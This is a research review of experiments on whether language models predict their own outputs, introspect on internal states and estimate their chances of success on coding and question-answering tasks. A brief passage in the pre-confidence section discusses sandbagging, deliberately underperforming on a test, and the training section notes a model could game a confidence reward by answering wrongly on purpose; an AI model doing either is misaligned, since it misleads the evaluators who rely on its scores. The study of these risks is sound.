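In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested whether models predict their own knowledge better than other models trained to predict it, and got mixed but mostly positive results. In October 2024, Binder and colleagues applied the same kind of comparison to many other properties of a model's answers. They ran a target model on many prompts and recorded a property of each output, such as its second character. They then fine-tuned (further trained) the target on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, paired with the recorded answers, and fine-tuned a second model on the same number and mix of facts about the target. Because fine-tuning slightly changes what a model does, the second model learned from the target's behaviour after the target's own fine-tuning, which if anything helped the second model.

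Both models then predicted the same properties of the target's behaviour on six datasets that neither had trained on. For example, a model trained to predict the second character of its Wikipedia completions might now have to predict the second character of the animal it would add to a list.

Before this training, models predicted themselves about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. It still got about half its predictions wrong, even though its outputs barely vary between runs. On some properties, such as the third word of its output, it did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

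The comparison with the outsider gave a clearer result:

| What the models predict | Target predicting itself | Outsider trained on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Short outputs of Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Short outputs of GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Whether Llama 70B gives in when a user asks "Are you sure?" | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

On short outputs, GPT-4o and Llama each predicted themselves better than the other model did. General ability can't explain this advantage, because GPT-4o was the more capable model but predicted Llama less accurately than Llama did. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

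Binder and colleagues also checked whether the outsider needed more data. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. Training might also have made the targets more predictable, so the researchers resampled the prompts to make behaviour about equally varied before and after training, and the results held.

The trained models also learned something about how likely each of their answers was, although the training examples gave only the target's most likely answer to each prompt. To test this, the researchers sampled each prompt 20 times at temperature 1 and compared the predicted shares with the actual ones. If a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, it should predict "a" as the second character 70% of the time. On lists of animals, training cut Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while the outsider's error was 21.3. Llama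 improved less on other properties.

### Changing the behaviour and asking again

A model might do well on these tests because it has memorised facts about itself. To check, the researchers took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it on 1,000 answers to ordinary prompts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. None of these answers concerned what GPT-4o would do, but the training changed GPT-4o's answers to other prompts.

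On prompts where the answer had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Predictions based on memorised facts would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new. Still, nearly two-thirds of the predictions missed the new behaviour.

Binder and colleagues call this evidence indirect. It rests on the assumption that another model trained on the same 1,000 answers would not have shifted in the same way. Part of the shift may have been a general habit, such as naming certain animals more often, which an outsider could also have learned from Claude's answers. Scoring an outsider that had seen those answers would show how much of the 35.4% needs a different explanation.

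### Where the advantage disappears

Even after training, models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of a response. This is consistent with the idea that models predict their answers by silently simulating them, since a model could hardly simulate a whole review before writing its first word.

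The training also transferred poorly. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances, it helped on one task that closely resembled the training but produced no consistent gain on the others. The models did not clearly improve at coordinating with copies of themselves.

Llama predicted fairly well whether it would give in to a doubting user, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour at least as well (bottom row of the table). Zeng and colleagues found something similar in newer models, which they trained to estimate how often an edit to a prompt would change an answer. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Qwen could then predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. Only one pairing, of Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, showed an advantage for self-prediction.

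Both tests involve predicting whether something added to the input will change a model's answer. To simulate that, the model would have to work out two answers silently and compare them. General knowledge of how models react to pressure or misleading edits may work better, and an outsider has that too. When Blandfort and Pawar gave a model and an outside analyst the same record of the model's past behaviour, the analyst predicted better.

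### The similarity objection

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a model may predict itself better than an outsider can only because it is more similar to itself. Suppose GPT-4o predicts Llama's answers mostly by working out what GPT-4o would write. It will be right about as often as the two models agree. Llama will be right more often when it predicts itself the same way, and the gap will measure how different the two models are.

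Their remedy is to compare a model with near-twins. They tested 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, including some that differed only in the random numbers that started their training. For pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured each model's actual preference as the difference between the log probabilities it gives to the two sentences:

$$D = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

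They then asked the model which sentence was better English and took its stated preference, $M$, from the probabilities of its possible replies. If model A has privileged access, its stated preferences should match its actual preferences better than they match a near-twin's.

A model's stated preferences correlated no more strongly with its own actual preferences than with those of a near-twin. Across 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed to some extent, the correlation never exceeded 0.25, even within one model, and it was only about 0.03 lower between unrelated models than within one. A second experiment, in which models chose the better next word, gave the same result for encyclopedia text, recent news, nonsense sentences and random words.

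Song and colleagues also looked for a "same model effect", an extra advantage beyond what similarity predicts. Its absence proves less than it seems to. Imagine that A's stated preferences are a readout of its own actual preferences, plus noise unrelated to any other model. Its agreement with another model B would then be

$$r(M_A, D_B) = r(M_A, D_A) \times r(D_A, D_B)$$

If A's agreement with itself is 0.20, its agreement would be 0.18 with a model whose preferences correlate with its own at 0.9, and 0.10 with one whose preferences correlate at 0.5. All three values lie on a straight line, so an analysis that looks for a jump above the line would find none, even though A was reading its own preferences.

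Their data are evidence against such a readout for a different reason. Once they allowed for similarity, agreement within a model was about 0.05 lower than the agreement between different models would suggest. This would be expected if stated and actual preferences both draw on a general knowledge of English that all the models share.

The experiment also doesn't test self-prediction directly. A model asked "Which sentence is better English?" could reasonably answer from its knowledge of grammar, even if it had perfect access to its own probabilities. None of the models had been trained in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues found little ability without such training. Song and colleagues mention this difference in training as a possible reason for the conflicting results, and accept that larger or closed models might behave differently.

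The objection therefore most weakens claims about untrained models, such as the average self-advantage that Naphade and colleagues reported. It does less damage to Binder and colleagues' experiment with changed behaviour, which compared two very similar models, GPT-4o before and after the extra training. On prompts where the two versions behaved differently, the later version's predictions matched its own behaviour more closely than they matched the earlier version's.

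### What an outsider is allowed to do

The apparent strength of the evidence for privileged access also depends on what the outsider may do. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter standard than that of Binder and colleagues, under which a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything a third party could do with the same amount of computation or less. They compare meeting a weaker standard to learning from a thermometer that one has a fever, which is not introspection because anyone could have read the thermometer.

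In one experiment, four models from OpenAI and Google wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature setting was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the true setting. They were no better at judging their own sentences than those of other models, and overall accuracy was no better than chance.

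This is good evidence that a model can produce a plausible self-report by reading its own text. It is weaker evidence about whether models have access to their internal states in general, because the sampling software applies the temperature after the network has computed its probabilities, so the network may have nothing to observe.

When the output is one word, self-prediction can hardly beat a third party who is allowed the same amount of computation. The third party can just run the model, which takes about as much computation as asking for a prediction and is almost always right at temperature 0. Binder and colleagues concede that this leaves their tasks without practical use. Self-prediction has a better chance when an answer follows thousands of tokens of reasoning, because a prediction then takes far less computation than a run. But their trained models failed on long outputs.

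### Modelling oneself and observing oneself

Part of the dispute over whether models introspect is about what "introspection" means. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that philosophers and psychologists disagree about what it is even in people. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic accepts that a model is better at modelling itself than other models are at modelling it. Lindsey attributes this to the model's access to its own learned abstractions, but does not think it shows that the model observes its own processing. Lindsey prefers to call predictions of the form "in situation X, I would do Y" self-modelling, self-knowledge or self-simulation.

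A model can describe itself accurately without observing what it describes. In one model that Lindsey and colleagues studied, the mechanism for judging whether a name was familiar appeared to work separately from the mechanisms that retrieved facts about the person. Such a model could correctly report that it knew about someone without examining what it knew.

Lindsey uses "introspection" only for reports about a current internal state, and sets four requirements. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state. The state must influence the report internally, so a model that infers its state from its earlier outputs doesn't count. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state. If researchers stimulate activity linked to love and the model completes "I am thinking about" with "love", it may not meet this last requirement, because the stimulation may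 only have made that word more likely.

To test for introspection in this sense, Lindsey inserted activation patterns linked to particular concepts into a model and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. Lindsey did not directly demonstrate the last of the four requirements.

These results concern a different ability from self-prediction. A model could detect a disturbance in its current activity and still be unable to predict what it will conclude after ten pages of reasoning. It could also predict its conclusion from a stable preference without observing any of its activity.

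### Answers that the input gives away

Singh and colleagues question whether such tests show that a model observes its own internal states. For that, they require both privileged access and second-order computation, meaning that the model must represent something about its own representations and not merely use them.

Singh and colleagues first re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues in which Llama learned, from examples in its prompt, to predict labels derived from its own internal activity. The example texts described actions, some of them unethical. Singh's team trained simple classifiers on the numerical codes that represent the input words before the network processes them. These classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as Llama did.

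They also derived labels from a direction in Llama's activity that was unrelated to the meaning of the texts. A model with access to its own activity could still have predicted these labels, but Llama's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always guessing the more common label.

For the injection test, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but they didn't change its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts. Even when "manipulation through the text" was offered as a third possible answer, the models couldn't reliably tell it apart from injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting that something is unusual, but not what kind of thing it is. They could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

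Later evidence on injection is mixed. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that models detect injections without reliably identifying the concept. Kulveit (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found more specific information inside a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model wrote that there was no injection, but its internal activity contained signs of detection. Including accurate information about introspection in the prompt raised sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false positives. With nine possible concepts, the information recovered about which one was present rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, compared with about 3.2 for perfect identification. This is more than detection alone would provide, but far too little to identify the concept reliably.

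In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated the main injection experiments on a wide range of models in December 2026 and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller argues that other explanations account for much of the apparent introspection, and that companies with access to the strongest models now have to show that those models are different.

None of this disproves the advantage that Binder and colleagues found on short outputs. Singh and colleagues accept that a silent simulation would count as privileged access, because an outsider can't recover the simulated answer from the prompt, and deny only that it requires second-order computation.

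They also single out an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues as the best-controlled positive result in the field. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between products such as flats or refrigerators according to randomly chosen weights for price, size and similar attributes. The training data included the choices but not the weights. The models' reports of how much each attribute mattered correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Before this training, the models' reports showed almost no correlation, so common sense about shoppers couldn't explain the result. The trained models may still have been recalling a stored description of their preferences, and an outsider who could sample enough choices could estimate the weights too.

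### An experiment that could decide between them

The remaining disagreement is about where the self-advantage comes from. To find out, researchers could build on Plunkett and colleagues' random weights by making several copies of one model and training each to choose products according to different weights. Each copy would then practise predicting its own choices, while the other copies would practise predicting that copy's choices from the same examples. All of them would be scored on kinds of product left out of the prediction practice, alongside a classifier that saw only the wording of the questions.

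The siblings would share nearly everything except the preferences in question. If they predicted a copy as well as it predicted itself, examples of behaviour would be enough to explain self-prediction. If the copy did better, its advantage would have to come from whatever in it encodes its preferences, since neither general ability nor overall similarity could explain the difference.

Researchers could also test whether a model predicts its choices by simulating itself or by relying on a stored self-description. They could temporarily change a copy's choices by steering, which means shifting its internal activations along a chosen direction. The copy's predictions should change as soon as its choices do if it simulates itself, and stay the same if it relies on a stored description. The direction would need to have no obvious meaning in words, because otherwise steering might change the predictions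 directly.

Even a clear result would leave open whether the model performs second-order computation. To establish that it does, Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model uses a representation of its own processing for other purposes, such as deciding when to hedge, and that this representation responds to the processing itself rather than to a cue that usually accompanies it.

The same copies could also make choices that require a long reasoning trace. A model that predicts its choice by simulating it before the first token should lose most of its advantage on these, but a stored description of a preference should remain useful as long as the reasoning is consistent with that preference.

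## Predicting success before the work starts

A model that cannot predict a long answer may still be able to tell whether it will get the answer right, because the question often shows some signs of how hard it is. For example, anyone can tell before starting that correcting a typo is easier than redesigning a database. Pre-confidence could therefore be useful on long tasks where models fail to predict the answer. So far, most models have ranked tasks by likely success somewhat better than chance, but have greatly overestimated how many they would complete.

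### Coding tasks and one-dollar contracts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on 1,140 short Python tasks. They showed each model a task, told it not to solve the task, and asked how likely it was to succeed in a single attempt. They also warned it that predicting success and then failing would be a very serious mistake. The model did the task in a separate session. The researchers set the reasoning budget to zero so that no model could solve the task before giving its estimate.

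Despite the warning, every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, so their estimates were better than chance at separating tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. More capable models were not generally less overconfident or better at telling these tasks apart. Only the Claude family improved on both as its models became more capable, and most Claude models were still worse at telling the tasks apart than several Llama and GPT models.

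The next experiment offered each model nine contracts in a row. Each contract paid \$1 for a correct solution to a Python task and charged \$1 for a wrong one. The model stated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. Earlier contracts and their outcomes stayed in the prompt, so the model could learn from them.

Half the tasks were ones the models could solve and half were ones they could not. If a model accepts a share $T$ of the solvable tasks and a share $F$ of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract in dollars is

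$$E[\text{profit}] = \tfrac{1}{2}T - \tfrac{1}{2}F$$

A model that accepts every contract breaks even, and a perfect forecaster earns 50 cents per contract. A model that accepts 95% of the solvable tasks and 90% of the unsolvable ones earns 2.5 cents. If it instead accepts 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones, it earns 20 cents, although it may rank the tasks in the same order as before.

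Claude Sonnet 3.5 roughly followed this pattern. Its AUROC did not improve over the nine contracts, but by the fifth it was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 gained most from experience, but every model's average estimate was still above 50% at the ninth contract.

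The choice of tasks makes this a weak test of self-knowledge. For most of the models, the solvable tasks were those they had all solved, and the unsolvable tasks were those they had all failed. A model could have earned the full 50 cents with only a general sense of which Python tasks are hard, and no knowledge of its own strengths.

### Whether the decisions were rational

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models acted roughly rationally on their estimates, but made poor decisions because those estimates were too high. A rational agent should accept a contract only when its estimated chance of success is above some cut-off, which may depend on how much the agent has already won or lost. The researchers grouped the decisions by current profit and found the cut-off that best fitted each group. Nearly all decisions agreed with these cut-offs.

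The cut-offs also reveal how a model weighs gains against losses. At the cut-off $p_T(w)$, an agent with wealth $w$ is indifferent between accepting and declining, so its utility function $u$ satisfies

$$p_T(w)\,u(w+1) + \bigl(1-p_T(w)\bigr)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

A model with a cut-off of 70%, for example, treats losing a dollar as about 2.3 times as bad as winning one is good. All the models were averse to risk in this sense. But caution doesn't fully protect a model that overestimates its chances. If the model with the 70% cut-off estimates an 80% chance of success on a task it would solve 40% of the time, it will accept the contract and lose 20 cents on average.

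The evidence for rationality is thinner than it first appears. Barkan and colleagues count it as a point in the models' favour that the computed utility always rises with wealth, but their equation guarantees this. It can be rearranged as

$$p_T(w)\,\bigl[u(w+1)-u(w)\bigr] = \bigl(1-p_T(w)\bigr)\,\bigl[u(w)-u(w-1)\bigr]$$

If any one extra dollar has positive value, every other dollar must too, as long as the cut-offs lie strictly between 0 and 1. The models also wrote the estimate before the decision, on the same line, so the decision could simply follow from the estimate. A model that habitually overstates its chances, but corrects for this by accepting only when its estimate is high, would look just like a risk-averse one.

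Still, the models did use their stated probabilities consistently. Bringing those numbers down to realistic levels would therefore probably improve their decisions.

### Estimates during long tasks

Barkan and colleagues tested longer work with 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes a reported problem in a real code repository. The model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and it estimated its chance of success after each call and again after submitting. The first estimate came long before the model could have finished the task, but it is not quite a pre-confidence, because it followed one tool call and the reasoning models could think before giving it.

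All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, although the researchers had expected estimates to improve as models learned more about each task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident. Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, distinguished solved tasks from failed ones significantly better after submitting than after the first call. The Sonnet models first improved at this and then fell below their starting point. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on those they went on to fail, so the gap opened early and later closed. Several recovered when asked to reflect on what they had submitted. Models with reasoning switched on did no better than the others.

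Safety researchers worry that a model might sandbag, or deliberately score below its true ability on a test. Overconfidence makes it harder to hit a chosen score, because the model has to know which questions it would otherwise get right. If it aims for 50% by deliberately answering half the questions wrong, and then fails some of the rest by accident, it will score well below its target. Barkan and colleagues expect that current models would miss by enough for testers to notice.

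### Before the work or after it

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates of success made before, during and after the work on harder tasks. The study used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about a hundred lines across four files. One agent attempted each task, and other agents running on the same model estimated its chance of success. The agent estimating before the work could read and search the repository but not run or change any code. The agent estimating afterwards saw the finished patch (the proposed code change) and could explore the repository with the patch applied. In another version, the agent estimating afterwards had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

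| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The most quoted result is that Gemini predicted 77% success and achieved 22%, but the 77% was its estimate after seeing the finished work. Before the work, its average estimate was 99%, which leaves almost no room to rate one task as harder than another. All three models made the same forecast of success or failure before the work on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right.

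Measured by AUROC, the early estimate separated successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary late review for all three models, although the early agent had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch raises the reviewer's confidence and draws its attention away from the task's difficulty. In one task, which involved a dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser, the early agent estimated a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on the exact name of an internal setting that it could not look up. The late reviewer saw code that seemed sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

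This result is far from certain, because none of the three differences is statistically significant. With 100 tasks and between 22 and 35 successes per model, the 95% confidence interval for Claude runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it. All three differences point the same way, but that would happen one time in four if they were independent and equally likely to go either way, and chance agreement is more likely here because the models worked on the same tasks. Barkan and colleagues, with about five times as many tasks, found significantly better discrimination after submission in four of ten models. Read cautiously, the two papers suggest that finishing a long coding task often does surprisingly little to improve a model's judgement of whether it has succeeded, but they do not establish that finishing makes that judgement worse.

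Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates when the work was 25%, 50% and 75% complete, and confidence usually fell as the work went on. Claude's average dropped from 58% to 17%, which is below its true success rate. But it dropped more on tasks that ended in success (46 points) than on those that ended in failure (38 points), so the drop didn't help in deciding which attempts to stop. Barkan's Sonnet models instead grew more confident, possibly because they were reporting on their own work, while Kaddour's estimates came from monitoring agents told to look for signs of confusion.

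Telling the late reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. In Claude and Gemini, it lowered confidence more on failed patches than on good ones, although these differences were not significant either. In GPT, it lowered confidence equally on both. Rescaling GPT's ordinary estimates with a standard statistical method, fitted to the known outcomes, cut the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the prompt to look for bugs. Anyone with a record of past results can therefore easily correct a model's general overconfidence this way, but not its ranking of the tasks.

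### Confidence in answers to questions

Question answering gives a clearer advantage to the later estimate. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* compares pre-confidence and post-confidence on nine sets of questions about facts, logic and mathematics. The first prompt tells the model not to solve the problem, but to consider briefly how complex it is and where it might go wrong, and then to output only a percentage. After the model has answered in full, a second prompt asks for the probability that its answer is correct. These are the AUROC figures for the two commercial models:

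| Questions | GPT-5.4, before | GPT-5.4, after | Claude Sonnet 4.6, before | Claude Sonnet 4.6, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Logic | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Most of the gains were small, and Claude got worse on logic. The average in mathematics rose from 0.61 to 0.77, almost entirely because of Claude, whose pre-confidence was no better than chance. The five open models improved slightly in every domain, by an average of 0.03 in mathematics.

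The calibration errors in this comparison are harder to apply to everyday use because neither right nor wrong answers make up more than 65% of any test set. A strong model solves nearly all the problems in an easy school mathematics set, so a test set with this mix must include far more failures than usual. A model that correctly gave itself a 95% chance of success on ordinary problems would look badly overconfident on it. AUROC doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on the proportion of right answers.

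However, Barkan and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Cash and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, in which many models were more overconfident after answering than before.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* by Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) examines what happens between the two estimates. The researchers compared six reasoning models with versions of the same models that lacked reasoning training. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. The researchers then cut off each reasoning trace at every 10% of its length, from 0% to 100%, and made the model give an answer and a confidence at each point. Even at 0%, the model answers before it gives its confidence, so the 0% result measures confidence in a direct answer, not pre-confidence.

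The reasoning models' confidence became steadily more accurate as their reasoning progressed. The other models' confidence showed no consistent improvement and sometimes became less accurate. The test used factual questions because reasoning changes few of the answers to them. In one example, a model gives the Athenian statesman Cleisthenes as its answer throughout, but its confidence rises when it states that he created a council of 500, falls when it brings up Pericles, and rises again when it rules Pericles out.

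Yoon and colleagues removed different parts of a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning traces, one at a time, to find out which parts help calibration. On trivia questions, the model's calibration error was 0.042 with the full trace and 0.150 with no trace. When they deleted passages where the model explicitly considered its own confidence, the error rose only to 0.063. When they deleted the alternatives and changes of direction, and kept only the steps that supported the final answer, it rose to 0.161, about as bad as with no trace. Making the models think for longer did not reliably help.

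### Why the two settings may differ

Answering a question often produces evidence about whether the answer is right. Finlay and colleagues give the example of a model asked how many people each flu patient infected. The model gave a pre-confidence of 0.8, then set up the wrong equation and got about 13.5. The answer had to be a whole number, so the model guessed 14 and gave a post-confidence of 0.3. The correct answer was 13.

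A software patch shows fewer warning signs of this kind, since a wrong patch can look as sensible as a right one. Tests provide the decisive evidence, but Kaddour's reviewers could not run any. They also saw the finished patch without the failed attempts that led to it, much like the traces from which Yoon and colleagues had deleted the alternatives. But a record of the work may not be enough. Kaddour's monitoring agents saw the work in progress, and only Gemini's distinguished success from failure better later on than at the first check.

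The early estimates were also based on different amounts of information. Kaddour's early agent could explore the code and think before giving a number, while the models in *Future Confidence Distillation* had only the question. When the first estimate is well informed, a second one has less to add. Letting Kaddour's late reviewers read the full record and run their own tests, on several hundred tasks, would show whether coding differs from question answering or whether the reviewers just lacked the evidence.

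### Training a model to estimate its chances

All these results come from models that had no special training for the task. Finlay and colleagues designed a training method, CALIBER, that teaches a model to state both pre-confidence and post-confidence and rewards each against a different target. The model writes its pre-confidence, then its trace, its answer and its post-confidence. During training it attempts each problem 32 times. With $c_i = 1$ for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the success rate over $N$ attempts is $\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i$, and the two confidence rewards for attempt $i$ are

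$$R^{\text{pre}}_i = 1 - (p_{\text{pre},i} - \hat p)^2, \qquad R^{\text{post}}_i = 1 - (p_{\text{post},i} - c_i)^2$$

The model also earns one point for a correct answer and one for following the format. Without the point for correctness, it could score well on the confidence reward by answering wrongly on purpose and stating a confidence of zero.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and six are correct, so $\hat p$ is 0.75. Here are four of the eight:

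| Attempt | Pre-confidence | Answer | Post-confidence | Pre reward | Post reward | Total with the other two rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | right | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 3.97 |
| B | 0.7 | right | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 3.84 |
| C | 0.9 | wrong | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 2.17 |
| D | 0.7 | wrong | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 2.96 |

The training algorithm compares the total scores of attempts at the same problem and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Attempts C and D are both wrong, but D scores 0.79 more, nearly all of it for stating lower confidence in its answer. A pre-confidence of 0.9 gets almost the same score whether the attempt succeeds or fails, because it is scored against the success rate over all eight attempts.

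Scoring pre-confidence against the single answer would also favour 0.75 on average, but with far more noise, since a pre-confidence of 0.9 would score 0.99 if the answer were right and 0.19 if it were wrong. The success rate would be the wrong target for post-confidence because it would reward a model for stating 0.75 about every answer, right or wrong.

The table also shows that the reward for pre-confidence varies much less than the other rewards. A pre-confidence of 0.7 earns only 0.02 more than one of 0.9. If all eight attempts started with the same pre-confidence, this reward would be equal for all of them and the model would learn nothing from it. Finlay and colleagues found that pre-confidence quickly collapsed to a handful of values when they trained everything at once, so they began with a warm-up that rewarded only pre-confidence and correct format.

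Their main results are for post-confidence. On mathematics problems like those used in training, a 7-billion-parameter model reached a calibration error of 0.028 and an AUROC of 0.806. The best method that trains a single confidence had a calibration error of 0.059. A 30-billion-parameter model reached a calibration error of 0.022 and an AUROC of 0.797. Accuracy was one to two percentage points lower than with training for correct answers alone.

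For pre-confidence, they report averages for the questions that each model went on to answer correctly and incorrectly:

| Questions | 7B: accuracy | 7B: pre-confidence when right / wrong | 30B: accuracy | 30B: pre-confidence when right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as in training | 78% | 0.79 / 0.63 | 82% | 0.94 / 0.91 |
| Trivia | 63% | 0.64 / 0.51 | 57% | 0.90 / 0.89 |
| Graduate-level science | 38% | 0.53 / 0.51 | 58% | 0.89 / 0.89 |
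| Obscure facts | 5% | 0.43 / 0.37 | 5% | 0.88 / 0.88 |

The smaller model's pre-confidence in mathematics averages about 0.75, close to its true success rate, and is clearly higher on problems it solves. The larger model's pre-confidence is about 0.9 on everything, including questions it gets wrong 95% of the time. A rival method that trained only pre-confidence, also with the success rate as the target, also worked poorly on the larger model. Its AUROC in mathematics was 0.681 for the 7B model and 0.508 for the 30B model.

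A better training recipe may exist. The warm-up took up 100 of the larger model's 500 training steps and 400 of the smaller model's, and the researchers appear to have chosen the final version of each model by its post-confidence. Swapping the two targets made calibration worse for both models on all three unfamiliar kinds of question. But this comparison, too, measured only post-confidence, so it doesn't establish that the success rate is the better target for pre-confidence.

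### What the training teaches

A model could learn from such training to recognise its own mistakes in general, or only to recognise when its answers are inconsistent. Yax and colleagues tried to separate the two by training ten open models to predict their accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions before answering. After training, the models' confidence followed their true accuracy on questions close to the training data, but followed the consistency of their answers in other domains. The models learned to track consistency earlier in training than accuracy, and only the ability to track consistency carried over to new datasets.

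On an unfamiliar subject, such a model will probably detect the questions on which it is uncertain between options but miss its confident errors, which users are also least likely to catch.

*Future Confidence Distillation* trains probes on the internal activity of an unmodified model, which often reveals more about the chance of success than the model's stated confidence. One probe learns to estimate from activity after the answer whether the answer is right. A second uses only activity from before the answer and learns to match the first probe's estimates. On logic questions, the second probe reached an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.63 for a probe trained directly on right and wrong labels from the same early activity, and 0.72 for the first probe. In mathematics, the gain over direct training was smaller, from 0.63 to 0.65.

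The second probe has no information about the particular answer to come. Its advantage probably comes from learning from graded probabilities, which, like the success rate in CALIBER, are less affected by luck than a single right or wrong answer. The advantage carried over to new datasets within a domain, but not reliably to other domains.

### Models that underestimate themselves

Quick experiments in *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 5 December 2026) seem to contradict the evidence of overconfidence. Variengien asked recent models to estimate their own scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and their estimates were too low. Claude Fable 5.2, a flagship model, gave itself about the same score as Claude Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line. Without a system prompt that named them, the models could identify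 their family but not their version or size.

The models could then freely use the web and coding tools to test their own abilities, but their estimates barely changed. Most of the change came from working out how recent their training data was and inferring that they must have been released after that date. Variengien suggests that a model's picture of itself comes largely from text about earlier models, even after millions of training episodes on very hard tasks.

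Models can also underestimate their knowledge of financial facts. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Nie, 2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts, such as stock prices and interest-rate decisions. GPT-5 answered 76% correctly but claimed to know only 38%, and it was right on 61% of those it said it did not know. These figures imply that it was right on nearly all the facts it claimed to know. Part of the gap may arise because a model can reasonably decline to say it knows a stock price and still pick the right one from a list.

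Both errors can occur in the same model because the questions are different. A capability index compares a model with other models, and a model trained mostly on text about its predecessors will tend to rate itself close to them. A forecast for one coding task depends on whether that task looks manageable. In an example from Kaddour and colleagues, an early agent justified an estimate of 72% by noting that the issue was clear, the error message pointed to the problem and the fix followed existing patterns. These reasons describe the task and leave out how often the model succeeds at such tasks. A model could rate itself no higher than a system from two years ago and also predict that such a system could easily fix this bug.

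Task difficulty also matters, because a model whose confidence hardly changes with difficulty will look overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. The larger CALIBER model came close to this, with a pre-confidence near 0.9 whether it got 5% or 82% of the questions right. The same confidence would be too low on a set where it got 98% right. Kaddour's tasks were hard for the models of early 2026, which solved about a quarter to a third of them. Stronger models that gave similar estimates on the same tasks would be less overconfident, and eventually underconfident, without being any better at judging their own abilities.

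One way to test this explanation is to ask a current model what share of a benchmark it will solve, and then ask for its chance of solving each task separately. The average of these chances should equal its estimate of the overall share. If the overall estimate is too low and the average is too high, the model probably isn't using its own record for either estimate.

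## Reading the coming answer from a model's internal activity

A model that can't predict its own answer may still contain information about that answer, and anyone can look for it in the internals of an open model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. For every token, each layer produces an activation, which is a list of a few thousand numbers that depends on that token and everything before it. At the last token of a prompt, the model has processed the whole question but written none of its reply. If the activation at that token predicts the final answer, the model contained some information about the answer before it wrote any reasoning.

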